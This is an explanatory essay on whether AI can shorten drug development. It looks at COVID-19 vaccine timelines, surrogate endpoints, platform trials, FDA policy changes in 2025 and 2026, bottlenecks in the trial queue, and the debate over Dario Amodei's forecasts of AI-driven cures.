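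Zasocitinib is good evidence that computation can help chemists make a better drug for a known target, but weaker evidence that it makes discovery faster. The modelling began in about 2016, and finding the compound took around four years, roughly the industry average. Approval in March 2027 would come about seven years after the compound was found.

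## What can shorten testing in humans

Trials and regulatory review take about eight years for a typical successful drug, and instant discovery would not shorten them. Part of that time is spent waiting for the disease to respond to treatment. Much of the rest is spent on recruitment, paperwork and fundraising, or lost because sponsors are reluctant to pay for the next trial before the last one has finished. People can reduce all of these avoidable delays, as they did for the first COVID-19 vaccines.

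### How the COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

Moderna developed its vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health. The calendar shows where the time went.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists in China publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Moderna settles on the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose (Phase I) |
| 29 May | Phase II begins |
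| 27 July | Phase III begins |
| 16 November | First Phase III results |
| 30 November | Moderna applies to the FDA |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days, so a computer that produced the design instantly would have brought the vaccine forward by only two days.

Moderna ran all three phases of testing for its COVID-19 vaccine but overlapped them. It started Phase III 13 days after publishing its first Phase I results, while Phase II was still under way, and it manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The FDA had already seen some of the data when Moderna applied, and it reached its decision 18 days later.

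Companies normally avoid starting Phase III and building a factory before Phase II ends, because a failure in Phase II would waste the money spent on both. In 2020 the US government took over much of this risk for Covid-19 vaccines. It promised Moderna up to $955 million for development, which covered the risk that the vaccine would fail, and ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Pfizer, which worked with the German company BioNTech, took no US money for development. It had a $1.95 billion order that guaranteed a buyer but would pay out only if the vaccine succeeded.

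Some publicly funded COVID-19 vaccines failed or were delayed. Merck abandoned two in January 2021, and CureVac's prevented only about half of cases. Sanofi and GSK lost months because their first formulation was too weak for older people, a kind of mistake Phase II is meant to catch.

The pandemic itself shortened Phase III. A vaccine trial ends when enough people have fallen ill to compare the two groups. If the vaccine works well, nearly all of those people are in the placebo group, so

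time to a result ≈ cases needed ÷ (people on placebo × share who fall ill each year)

Moderna planned for about 150 cases and gave a placebo to about 15,000 people, who fell ill at a rate of roughly 6% a year. The table shows how long the same trial would take if the infection were rarer.

| Share falling ill each year | Time to 150 cases |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2 months |
| 0.6% | 20 months |
| 0.1% | 10 years |

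The vaccine's effect was also very large. In the final analysis, 185 people given the placebo and 11 given the vaccine had caught COVID-19. A treatment that prevented a fifth of cases would have needed a much bigger trial to distinguish its effect from chance.

Decades of research had already solved the problems that usually make a drug fail, and the vaccine took 17 years if counted from the research on SARS. That research, done after 2003, identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as the right target. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way of altering mRNA so that it caused less inflammation, and in 2017 other researchers described how to hold a coronavirus spike in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. Moderna had also tested earlier mRNA vaccines in people.

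Faster testing meant that less was known about the vaccines' safety when they were first authorised. The FDA asked for a median of two months' follow-up before emergency authorisation, and doctors only recognised a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, after millions of people had been vaccinated. Moderna's vaccine received full approval in January 2022, only 22 months after the first trial dose, so the lower standard for emergency use explains little of the difference from an ordinary eight-year programme.

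### What would carry over to Alzheimer's disease?

Funding would be the easiest measure to apply to other diseases. A government could pay for Alzheimer's trials in advance, commit to buying a successful drug before one existed, or fund several approaches at once. Regulators could also review the data as they arrived.

Companies could overlap Phases II and III, but it would be expensive. In Paul and colleagues' model, about a third of drugs pass Phase II. If companies started both phases at the same time for every drug, 4.6 drugs would enter Phase III for each approval instead of 1.6. This would save up to 2.5 years but raise the cost per approval from $873 million to about $1.3 billion. Companies could recover some of the money by stopping Phase III when Phase II failed. But the waste would be greater for Alzheimer's drugs, which fail more often than average, and companies would have to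 choose the Phase III dose with little evidence.

Overlapping the phases of testing has worked outside a pandemic when a drug's effect was obvious early. Merck kept enlarging the first trial of the cancer drug Keytruda until it had more than 1,200 patients, and the FDA approved the drug in 2014, about three and a half years after the trial began.

Alzheimer's disease has no such early signal. In the main trial of lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid from the brain, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, and patients on the drug by 1.21. Recruiting the almost 1,800 participants took about two years. Better organisation could have shortened recruitment, but not the 18 months of treatment.

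A shorter trial would need more patients. Suppose the drug slows decline steadily, so that the difference between the groups after six months is a third of what it is after 18. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so a six-month trial would need nine times as many if patients' scores varied as much at six months as at 18. Scores usually vary less over a shorter period, which might reduce this to about three times as many. Companies could therefore save some time by running larger trials, but they would have to find thousands more patients at the right stage of the disease. Prevention trials take even longer. One trial of lecanemab in people who have amyloid but no symptoms treats each participant for about four years.

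The biggest difference between developing COVID-19 vaccines and Alzheimer's drugs is in the earlier research. By 2020, vaccine developers had good reason to think that antibodies against the coronavirus spike protein would protect people, while Alzheimer's researchers still disagree about how much of the disease amyloid explains.

### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Another way to avoid the wait is to measure something that changes sooner. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

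The scheme grew out of the AIDS crisis and worked well there. Drugs that suppressed HIV in the blood turned out to keep people alive, and the US death rate from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

A measurement can track a disease closely and still be a bad surrogate. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. In a randomised trial published in 1989, two of these drugs did this but more than doubled the number of deaths. To check a surrogate properly, researchers need several trials showing that treatments which improve it also improve the outcome patients care about. That evidence takes years to collect, so AI can't produce a reliable surrogate just by finding patterns in medical records.

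Cancer drugs provide the largest record of using surrogate endpoints. Chen, Joshi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that these endpoints shortened cancer trials by about 11 months compared with waiting to measure survival. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, each for more than five years. The FDA converted 63% to regular approval, but only 43% had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or better. The figures differ because the FDA often accepted another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grew, as confirmation.

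Companies had withdrawn 22% of the uses, and trials of the remaining 15% were still running. A patient who took one of these drugs in its first few years had a less than 50% chance that later research would prove it helped.

Confirmatory trials are often late, because a company that can already sell its drug has less reason to hurry and patients have less reason to risk a placebo. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those trials had missed their original deadline. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Since the end of 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

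In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid, although the agency's outside advisers thought the evidence of benefit was too weak. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 without completing a confirmatory trial. Lecanemab received accelerated approval on the same basis in January 2023 and regular approval six months later, because its large trial had already finished. The BACE1 drugs also lowered amyloid, but some made patients slightly worse. Whether lowering amyloid reliably predicts benefit may therefore depend on the type of drug.

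### Testing several drugs in one trial

Companies usually set up a new trial for each drug, with its own contracts, sites and control group. A platform trial tests several drugs at once against a shared control group, and researchers can add or drop drugs as results come in.

Suppose four companies each need 500 patients on their drug and 500 on placebo. Separate trials would need 4,000 patients, while a platform trial with one shared placebo group would need 2,500. Volunteers' chance of receiving a real drug would also rise from 50% to 80%, which makes them easier to recruit.

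In March 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial began testing treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. In mid-June, its researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. They also found within months that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were prescribing, did not help. Staff at more than 170 hospitals could enrol patients with a short form, and the researchers took much of the follow-up data from health service records.

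Elsewhere, doctors ran hundreds of trials that were too small to give reliable answers. FDA officials later examined 2,895 groups of patients in COVID-19 treatment trials around the world and found that only about 5% were in trials that were both randomised and large enough to be reliable.

RECOVERY had advantages that most trials lack. The drugs already existed, so doctors knew the doses and side effects, and the outcome, death within 28 days, could be measured quickly. But the design also works for slower diseases. The HEALEY platform in the United States has tested drugs for ALS since 2020, with about 160 patients and 24 weeks of treatment for each drug. The first four drugs all failed on their main outcome. Researchers learned this without setting up four separate trials, and the sites were ready for the next drug.

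Companies that join a platform trial give up some control. They have to accept a common protocol and, often, a direct comparison with a rival's drug. A platform also needs funding before any particular company benefits, and RECOVERY's came mainly from the British government.

### Why companies start trials in Australia and China

In Australia, a company can begin most early trials once a hospital's ethics committee has approved the plan and the company has notified the regulator. It doesn't need an application like the American IND. Small companies can also reclaim up to 43.5% of eligible research costs from the government.

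The FDA takes no more than 30 days to respond to a first IND, so its review is only a small part of the difference. Preparing the application takes longer, especially making the drug to the agency's standard and documenting it in enough detail. A company that starts in Australia still has to do most of this work before larger American trials, but it learns sooner whether the drug is worth the effort.

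China made trials quicker through reforms that began in 2015. Since 2018, companies have been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and China has since added a 30-day route for some drugs. Doctors can also run small early studies, particularly of cell therapies, with their hospital's approval.

In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026), who campaigns for trial reform, calls China a natural experiment in what faster trials can do. Chinese companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals in which large Western drug companies buy rights to a drug, up from zero a decade ago. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faster trials, because investment, scientific training and the number of Chinese biotechnology companies all grew over the same period. Still, the industry probably could not have grown so fast if every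 drug had waited years for its first human data.

Early results from abroad don't always count towards an American approval. In 2022 the FDA rejected sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial had taken place entirely in China, partly because the agency wanted results from patients more like those in the United States.

The US health department released Operation Trialblazer, its plan to speed up drug research, as the country was losing trials to China. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports doubts that the plan will be enough for the US to catch up.

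### FDA changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA tried to save time with the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which it announced in June 2025. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12, if its product served a national priority such as affordability or an unmet medical need. By November 2026, the agency had awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

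An eight-month saving is useful, but it is only 5% of a 13.5-year project. The 12 approvals also included the gene-editing treatment Casgevy and a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, both of which built on products already on the market, so fewer than 12 were new medicines.

Very fast reviews need experienced staff. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before. Giving some drugs priority may delay the review of others.

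The voucher scheme may already be over. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who created it, resigned in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no new vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the scheme, but the health department says it is continuing. McGovern says career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the scheme.

The policy of accepting one pivotal trial affects many more drugs. The officials Prasad and Makary pointed out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that the law had allowed this since 1997 if other evidence supports the trial, such as how the drug works, animal studies or results from similar drugs. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), reads the June draft as widening the circumstances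 in which a single trial is enough.

Dropping the second trial saves more money than time, because companies usually run both at once. It also frees patients for other trials. The risk of approving a useless drug depends on what share of the drugs entering Phase III work. Suppose a good drug passes a trial 90% of the time and a useless one passes 2.5% of the time. If half the drugs work, about 3% of those that pass a single trial will be useless. If only a tenth work, 20% will be. Requiring two successful trials would reduce that 20% to less than 1%. A single trial is therefore a reasonable standard where the biology is well understood, but in a field with as many failures as Alzheimer's disease, it is reasonable only if the supporting evidence is strong.

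### Treatments for one patient

Some diseases have too few patients for an ordinary trial. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ, whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. They used a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation, and the work took about six months.

The FDA's "plausible mechanism" framework, which Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad introduced in November 2025, is for treatments like this. The February 2026 draft covers gene editing and RNA-based drugs for very rare conditions. According to BioSpace's *FDA's Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments*, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that one well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence can support approval. A company would rely partly on evidence that the treatment corrects the known cause of the disease.

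Under the framework, companies must still meet the FDA's existing standards, and the agency is not creating a new type of approval, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. By July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, was distancing the agency from policies that Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. The framework is too new to have a record of how much time it saves.

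Regulation is only part of the problem for these therapies. According to Teslo, the scientists who treated KJ have the science they need to treat the next child, but can't easily do so because manufacturing costs too much. Some of that cost comes from regulatory requirements, and the FDA could reduce it by letting a company reuse safety and manufacturing data when it changes only the part of the therapy that matches the mutation.

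In October 2026 the FDA announced another framework, for rare diseases more broadly. An analyst quoted in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) said it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game". Predictable rules can save time even if they are no looser, because companies often run extra studies to guard against objections that the FDA never raises. But this only works if policies last, and the agency's leadership keeps changing. Diamantas resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner became the third person to lead the FDA in 2026 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

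### Clinical Trial Abundance

Clinical Trial Abundance is a set of US policy proposals for making trials cheaper and more numerous. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has published many of them, and Teslo is one of their best-known advocates. The proposals include:

- a faster route into small early trials, similar to Australia's;
- one ethics review for a trial with many sites, instead of one at each hospital;
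- large, simple trials within ordinary medical care, like RECOVERY;
- better payment for volunteers, without tax;
- publication of more of the documents that companies and regulators exchange, so that newer companies can learn from them.

Paul and colleagues' model suggests that lower trial costs could matter as much as lower discovery costs. Before the cost of capital, halving the cost of all three trial phases would cut the cost per approval by about $274 million, compared with $219 million if discovery were free. With the cost of capital included, free discovery would save more, at $674 million compared with $453 million for halving trial costs.

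Shorter trials would also change which drugs companies attempt. In 2015 the economists Budish, Roin and Williams found that companies invest less in treating cancers that require longer trials. Someone with an early tumour may live for many years, so a company that has to show its drug extends survival uses up much of its patent term waiting for results.

The argument most relevant to AI is that trials produce the human data that models of disease lack, which Teslo calls irreplaceable. If small human studies cost much less, researchers could test a biological idea in 20 patients before building a programme around it, and developers could train models on the failures as well as the successes.

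The main objection is that some of the expense protects people. Reformers have to cut ethics reviews that only repeat the questions of nine other committees while keeping those that stop dangerous studies. Simple trials also suit drugs whose side effects doctors already understand. A new molecule needs closer monitoring, which makes RECOVERY's methods harder to copy in early trials.

People who accept the case for reform may still back discovery. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an early-stage biotech investor agrees that the rising cost of clinical development is the main cause of Eroom's law, but puts most of his effort into new discovery technology because he expects it to produce better medicines. Reform and discovery can support each other, since better drugs are more likely to succeed in trials, and more drugs become worth testing when trials are easier to run.

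### What AI can speed up in a trial

AI can shorten the work around a trial more easily than the trial's medical part, and the best evidence is for recruitment. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, researchers randomly assigned 4,476 potential participants in a heart failure trial to screening by staff alone or by staff using a language model that searched patients' medical records. Staff using the model enrolled 35 people, compared with 19 for staff alone. These are small numbers from one hospital group, but randomised evidence is rare for claims about AI in drug development. In a smaller test by the National Institutes of Health, a program called TrialGPT reduced the time clinicians spent matching patients to trials by about 40%.

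The figures on site selection come from companies with a commercial interest. McKinsey, which advises drug makers on AI, says choosing better sites can speed up enrolment by 10% to 15%. That would cut about two months from the median enrolment time of 16.3 months.

AI also writes documents quickly. Merck reported that its software cut the time needed to write a first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80. This saves one writer two and a half weeks of work in a programme that lasts years, but similar savings on protocols, contracts and answers to regulators could add up.

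Simulated control groups are more ambitious. A model predicts how each volunteer would fare on placebo, using records from past patients. A company could compare treated patients with these predictions alone, but any error in the model would then look like an effect of the drug. A safer method keeps a real placebo group and uses the predictions to remove some of the random variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the real outcomes, then

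patients needed = usual number × (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.4, the trial needs 16% fewer patients, and with 0.7 it needs about half as many. The European Medicines Agency accepted a version of this method in 2022. The method shortens recruitment, but each patient still has to take the drug for as long as before.

If AI halved both enrolment times in Phases II and III and the typical 17 months of gaps between trials, a programme would finish about two years sooner. That is similar to what AI has probably saved in discovery so far, and it would require no new biology. But none of the measured results comes close to showing such a saving across a whole programme, and none of these tools speeds up the lung scarring or memory loss that some trials have to measure.

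### The queue for trials

All of this depends on a drug being able to enter a trial when it is ready. AI could make that harder by producing candidates faster than the rest of the system can test them.

If 5,000 people develop a disease each year and 5% of them join a trial, a company that needs 250 patients can recruit them in a year. If four such companies start at once, each takes about four years. Extra money won't increase the number of people who develop the disease, but better recruitment could shorten the wait by persuading more than 5% of them to take part.

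The same thing can happen with clinics, specialist doctors and laboratories. If sites can start 100 Phase II trials a year and 200 suitable candidates arrive each year, then after five years 500 candidates are waiting, and a new one would wait another five years. Few companies would keep paying for a drug that long, so most of the excess candidates would be rejected. This may already be happening. When companies stop a trial early and give a reason, they now cite a sponsor decision or a business reason in 6 in 10 cases, up from 3 in 10, according to The Priority Review's *Aumseqa, Baxfendy, and Boehringer Ingelheim* (2026). But companies can also cite business reasons when a drug is simply disappointing.

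Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI, predicted this kind of congestion in *The Fruits of AI Drug Abundance*, an October 2026 essay for his site LifeSciVC. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) sets out Booth's argument. AI lets small teams design molecules that once required a large company, but the models work best near targets and chemistry that researchers already understand, so companies produce many candidates for the same targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets, and more than 30 for each of at least 30 targets. He expects shortages of capacity for animal safety studies and manufacturing, competition for trial patients, and many drugs that are no better than existing ones. He thinks the industry's productivity will get worse for three to five years before it improves.

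As a precedent, Booth cites a 2001 warning by analysts at Lehman Brothers and McKinsey that the human genome would give the industry too many unproven targets and raise its failure rate. The precedent is imperfect, because genomics offered too many unfamiliar targets, while Booth worries that AI will produce too many drugs for familiar ones. Those drugs should fail less often because they don't work, and more often because their markets are too crowded.

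Other counts confirm the crowding. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is biopharma doing enough to advance novel targets* (2026) finds that about 2% of the targets under active research have 50 or more drugs each. According to *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, companies have more than 300 clinical programmes against CD19, a protein on certain immune cells. Much of this crowding happened before AI could have caused it. Crowding may still help patients, as Booth accepts, because the best of many similar drugs can be much better than the first.

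The evidence that a queue has already formed is weaker. *Uneven Frontiers*, from the venture capital firm a16z, points out that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled while approvals have stayed at about 50 a year. But trials take so long that much of the increase could not have shown up in approvals yet.

Pearlman reaches a similar conclusion to Booth's for a different reason. He compares drug development to a motorway with one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota. The toll booth is the test of whether a drug helps patients. He argues that AI has hardly changed this step, since AI-discovered drugs have so far done well in Phase I but only about as well as usual in Phase II.

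The toll booth comparison combines delay and failure, which need different solutions. A toll booth only delays cars, whereas most drugs that enter Phase II fail there. More sites, patients and funding would shorten the wait without making any drug more likely to work. Better knowledge of disease would help more drugs succeed, but they would still need sites where they could be tested.

A surplus of candidates can also help if companies can pick out the better ones. Suppose the number of candidates doubles, the new ones are as good as the old, and the number of trials stays the same. Companies then have to reject half the candidates before Phase I. If they choose at random, the likelihood of approval for those that enter trials stays at 8%. If they use a new test whose results have a correlation of 0.2 with benefit in patients, it rises to about 10%. With a correlation of 0.4, it rises to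 about 13%, which would increase approvals by more than half.

The gain would be smaller if the candidates all acted on the same target, because they would tend to fail together.

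## What the drug record shows about AI and the pace of science

For 60 years, drug researchers got better tools but produced fewer new drugs per dollar. Some people see this as a warning about AI's effect on science as a whole. If AI automates discovery in other fields, results may arrive faster than the steps that stay slow can handle them.

### The argument from drugs to science

The argument has five premises:

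1. Between 1950 and 2010 the tools of drug discovery improved enormously.
2. Over the same period the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about a hundredfold.
3. Better tools didn't prevent the fall because slower and more expensive steps, above all trials in people, limited the result.
4. AI that automates research is one more improvement in the tools of discovery.
5. Other sciences also depend on steps that better discovery tools don't speed up.

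If all five are true, automating discovery will bring people few extra benefits until the slower steps change.

Teslo made a version of this argument in July 2026. She treats scientific progress as a rough stand-in for intelligence, and takes Eroom's law as evidence that more intelligence doesn't by itself produce more medicines.

The record firmly supports the claims that tools improved and output per dollar fell. It is less clear how much the tools helped, because cheap generics, stricter safety standards and higher spending affected productivity at the same time. If the tools made research ten times as productive and everything else made it a thousand times less productive, output per dollar would still have fallen a hundredfold. Eroom's law therefore shows only that better tools weren't enough to offset the other causes, and they may still have helped a lot.

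### Why AI might break the pattern

The best-known case for optimism is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, so he has a large financial interest in the question. He envisions AI as a "virtual biologist" rather than just another tool. It would choose questions, design experiments, direct laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new ways of measuring things.

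Amodei accepts that slow experiments, poor data and the complexity of living things would hold such a system back at first. Extra pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes, and he suggests asking in the same way what else limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. But he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

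Amodei bases his estimate of the speed-up on his view that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new method of measuring or altering living things. He guesses that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

He gives several reasons for thinking that talent is what limits these discoveries. The same few people tend to make them, often in small projects that nobody expected much from. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

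This argument addresses the right part of the timeline, because research on a drug's target typically takes 25 years to mature, which leaves far more time to save than the 5.5 years of the early stages. But CRISPR is an example chosen with hindsight. A scientist in 1990 who investigated every curious feature of bacteria would have spent time and money on a great many experiments that led nowhere. This makes it hard to estimate how many discoveries could have come earlier by looking only at the ones that turned out to matter.

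Amodei also expects trials to become faster. He blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, since researchers need large trials to detect small benefits. The standard formula for trial size supports him. If a drug improves patients' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs about 400 patients in each group, and recruiting all 800 takes 40 months at 20 a month. A drug with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations needs only 25 in each group, so recruitment takes two and a half months. If researchers then follow every patient for a year, the trial takes about 15 months instead of 52.

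Doctors would learn much less about safety from the smaller trial. With 25 people on the drug, there is only a 22% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 100. Regulators would have to ask for more patients or accept that some harms would be discovered only after approval. Even for a very effective drug, treatment would still last a year unless the benefit was obvious sooner.

Amodei imagines a drug taking about a year from start to finish, with each disease needing a few attempts. His example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months and he thinks could have taken about two. Few other diseases have the conditions that made those trials so quick.

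Amodei repeated part of this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". In the transcript Patel, not Amodei, supposes that trials would take one year. Teslo's reply for Asimov Press quotes this as Amodei's prediction, although the figure is close to the one in Amodei's essay.

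Amodei also told Patel that AI would find drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline would "get jammed up". He wants regulators to simplify a system designed for drugs with small benefits and serious side effects. On this point he agrees with the people who worry about a queue for trials.

The public forecasts of Anthropic's CEO became bolder during 2026. In September, after Claude had found what may be a new gene-editing mechanism, he said AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). Sina's Chinese report, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), includes an important condition, that people apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

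In November, before its stock market listing, Anthropic showed investors a video in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" and that he thought this would take less than a decade (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). The deadline has hardly changed since his 2024 essay, which put the main gains 7 to 12 years away on an aggressive timetable, between 2031 and 2036.

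### Why the slow steps might stay slow

Teslo compares medicine with housing. People have known how to build better homes for decades, but homes cost more than ever because the obstacles are political. She also points to Adaptimmune, which brought two treatments for rare cancers to market but was still struggling to survive because of their development costs. Faster discovery would not have solved that problem, since the company already had drugs that worked.

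Osteoporosis is a better test of her view, because researchers have a good animal model of the disease. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that protect the rats usually protect people. According to Asimov Press, 84% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. A Phase III trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break bones.

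This suggests that even very good predictions don't attract investment if proving the benefit is still slow and expensive. But osteoporosis is an imperfect test of this, because cheap generics already treat it, so a new drug would be hard to sell even if the trial cost much less.

In cancer research, Budish and colleagues estimated that bringing treatments to market a year sooner would increase research investment by 7% to 23%. If AI produced better drug candidates for every disease but trials took as long as they do now, companies would probably favour diseases where trials give quick results, and patients with diseases that need long trials would benefit least.

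Scannell told Lubroth that some problems are "technoscientific", like the Apollo moon landings, and can be solved with enough engineers and money. Others are "sociotechnical", and solving them takes economic, regulatory and practical changes that happen together over many years. Refrigerated food is an example, because a kitchen refrigerator is of limited use until farms, lorries and shops have refrigeration too. Scannell, who borrows the distinction from the innovation scholar Fred Steward, puts AI in drug research mostly in the sociotechnical group.

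Scannell illustrates the delay with David Shaywitz's analogy to American factories. Before electricity, a factory had one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners quickly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, but they kept the shafts and belts, and productivity hardly rose. The big gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories to deliver power to each workstation. Scannell suspects that many companies that call themselves "AI-native" have likewise adopted the new technology without reorganizing their work around it.

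The analogy is better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent limit, since electricity did eventually transform factories. Drug development may be harder to reorganise, because a factory owner could move the machines without asking anyone, while a drug company also needs hospitals, insurers and regulators to change. But factory owners had to find the new layout by trial and error, and AI might help people find a better arrangement sooner.

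Scannell also warned Lubroth that markets would respond to cheaper discovery. If 100 companies had promising candidates but hospitals could run only ten trials, the hospitals could charge much more for each trial. Much of the money that AI saved would then go to the hospitals, and patients would get no more drugs. He thinks whoever controls the remaining bottlenecks may profit most, even if the whole system improves only a little.

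In December 2026 *MIT Technology Review* rejected Amodei's timetable. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the article says that drugs typically spend seven years in human testing, that no algorithm can skip this, and that the technology industry has never created a successful drug company. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November but still had no drug in human trials.

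Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, gave the magazine a less dramatic account and described the progress as gradual. He said Pfizer uses AI "for everything", including summarizing thousands of safety reports from 140 countries, and hopes to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. Doubling that number would be a very large improvement by the industry's standards, but far less than ending four of the most common kinds of illness.

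Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, also called Amodei's forecast impossible, according to Constantin. It is nearly impossible at the usual pace, because a drug that spends eight years in trials and review would have to start trials by late 2028 to win approval by late 2036. About one such candidate in 13 wins approval, and cancer alone would need many different drugs. But Amodei doesn't expect the usual pace, so the length of past trials doesn't refute him. His critics also need to show that trials can't become much shorter or that AI can't choose much better drugs.

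### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on whether AI can predict what a drug will do in people. Shaywitz writes that AI does well when it has enough relevant data, a clear objective, and feedback that is quick, cheap and trustworthy. Predicting the shapes of proteins met these conditions unusually well because laboratories had spent decades measuring real structures. Predicting whether a drug will help a patient does not meet them. Even the same experiment on the same type of cell can give different results in different laboratories.

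Amodei would reply that a virtual biologist can run new experiments and isn't limited to existing data. That works for cells and animals, but evidence about people has to come from studying people, which is slow. In Paul and colleagues' model, Phases I and II together take four years. An AI system that waited for Phase II results before choosing its next drugs could complete only two rounds in a decade, even if it analysed the results instantly. If small human studies could produce useful results in six months, it could complete 20. The system could learn more from each round by running many trials at once, but it still couldn't use the results to plan the next round until it had them.

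Mahajan has a more limited hope of predicting which patients will respond to a drug. The company Artera AI trained a model on samples from old prostate cancer trials to identify which men a hormone-blocking treatment would help, and the FDA approved the model. About 95% of cancer drugs fail, and Mahajan would count it as a success if models like this one brought that down to 70%, which would mean six times as many drugs succeeding. He admits it isn't obvious that this work has brought any benefit yet.

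People also disagree about how readily institutions will adapt. Amodei told Patel that in rich countries it is hard for regulators to stop a product that is clearly the best available and very profitable. He worries more about poor countries, where markets work less well. Teslo writes that an employee of an AI company went further and told her AI would soon be persuasive enough to overcome the political obstacles, but she was not convinced.

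Institutions seem to move quickly when a government badly wants a result, and slowly when the benefit is spread over many companies and future patients. During the pandemic, governments changed how they ran and funded trials within months, and China's reforms helped build a large biotechnology industry in about a decade. But researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials. In her Asimov Press article, Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process, rather than the science, for the delay.

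Amodei predicts that AI will produce drugs with very large effects. Regulators would find it easier to justify short trials if patients were obviously recovering, as happened with HIV drugs in the 1990s. They will face much less pressure to change the rules if AI mostly produces modest improvements on existing drugs.

The remaining disagreement is about whether past tools are a good guide to an AI that does the research itself. Most earlier tools made one task faster, and people still decided what to do with the results. An AI that made better decisions could also reduce the number of experiments. For example, a project might need ten rounds of work, each with a month of planning and a three-month experiment.

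| Change | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 months |
| Planning takes no time | 10 | 30 months |
| Planning takes no time and the experiments are better chosen | 5 | 15 months |

Making the planning instant saves a quarter of the time, and choosing better experiments as well raises the saving to more than 60%. The flat success rate in trials suggests that earlier tools did little to improve the choice of candidates, or that something else cancelled out the improvement. If AI does choose better, its effect may be larger than the historical record suggests.

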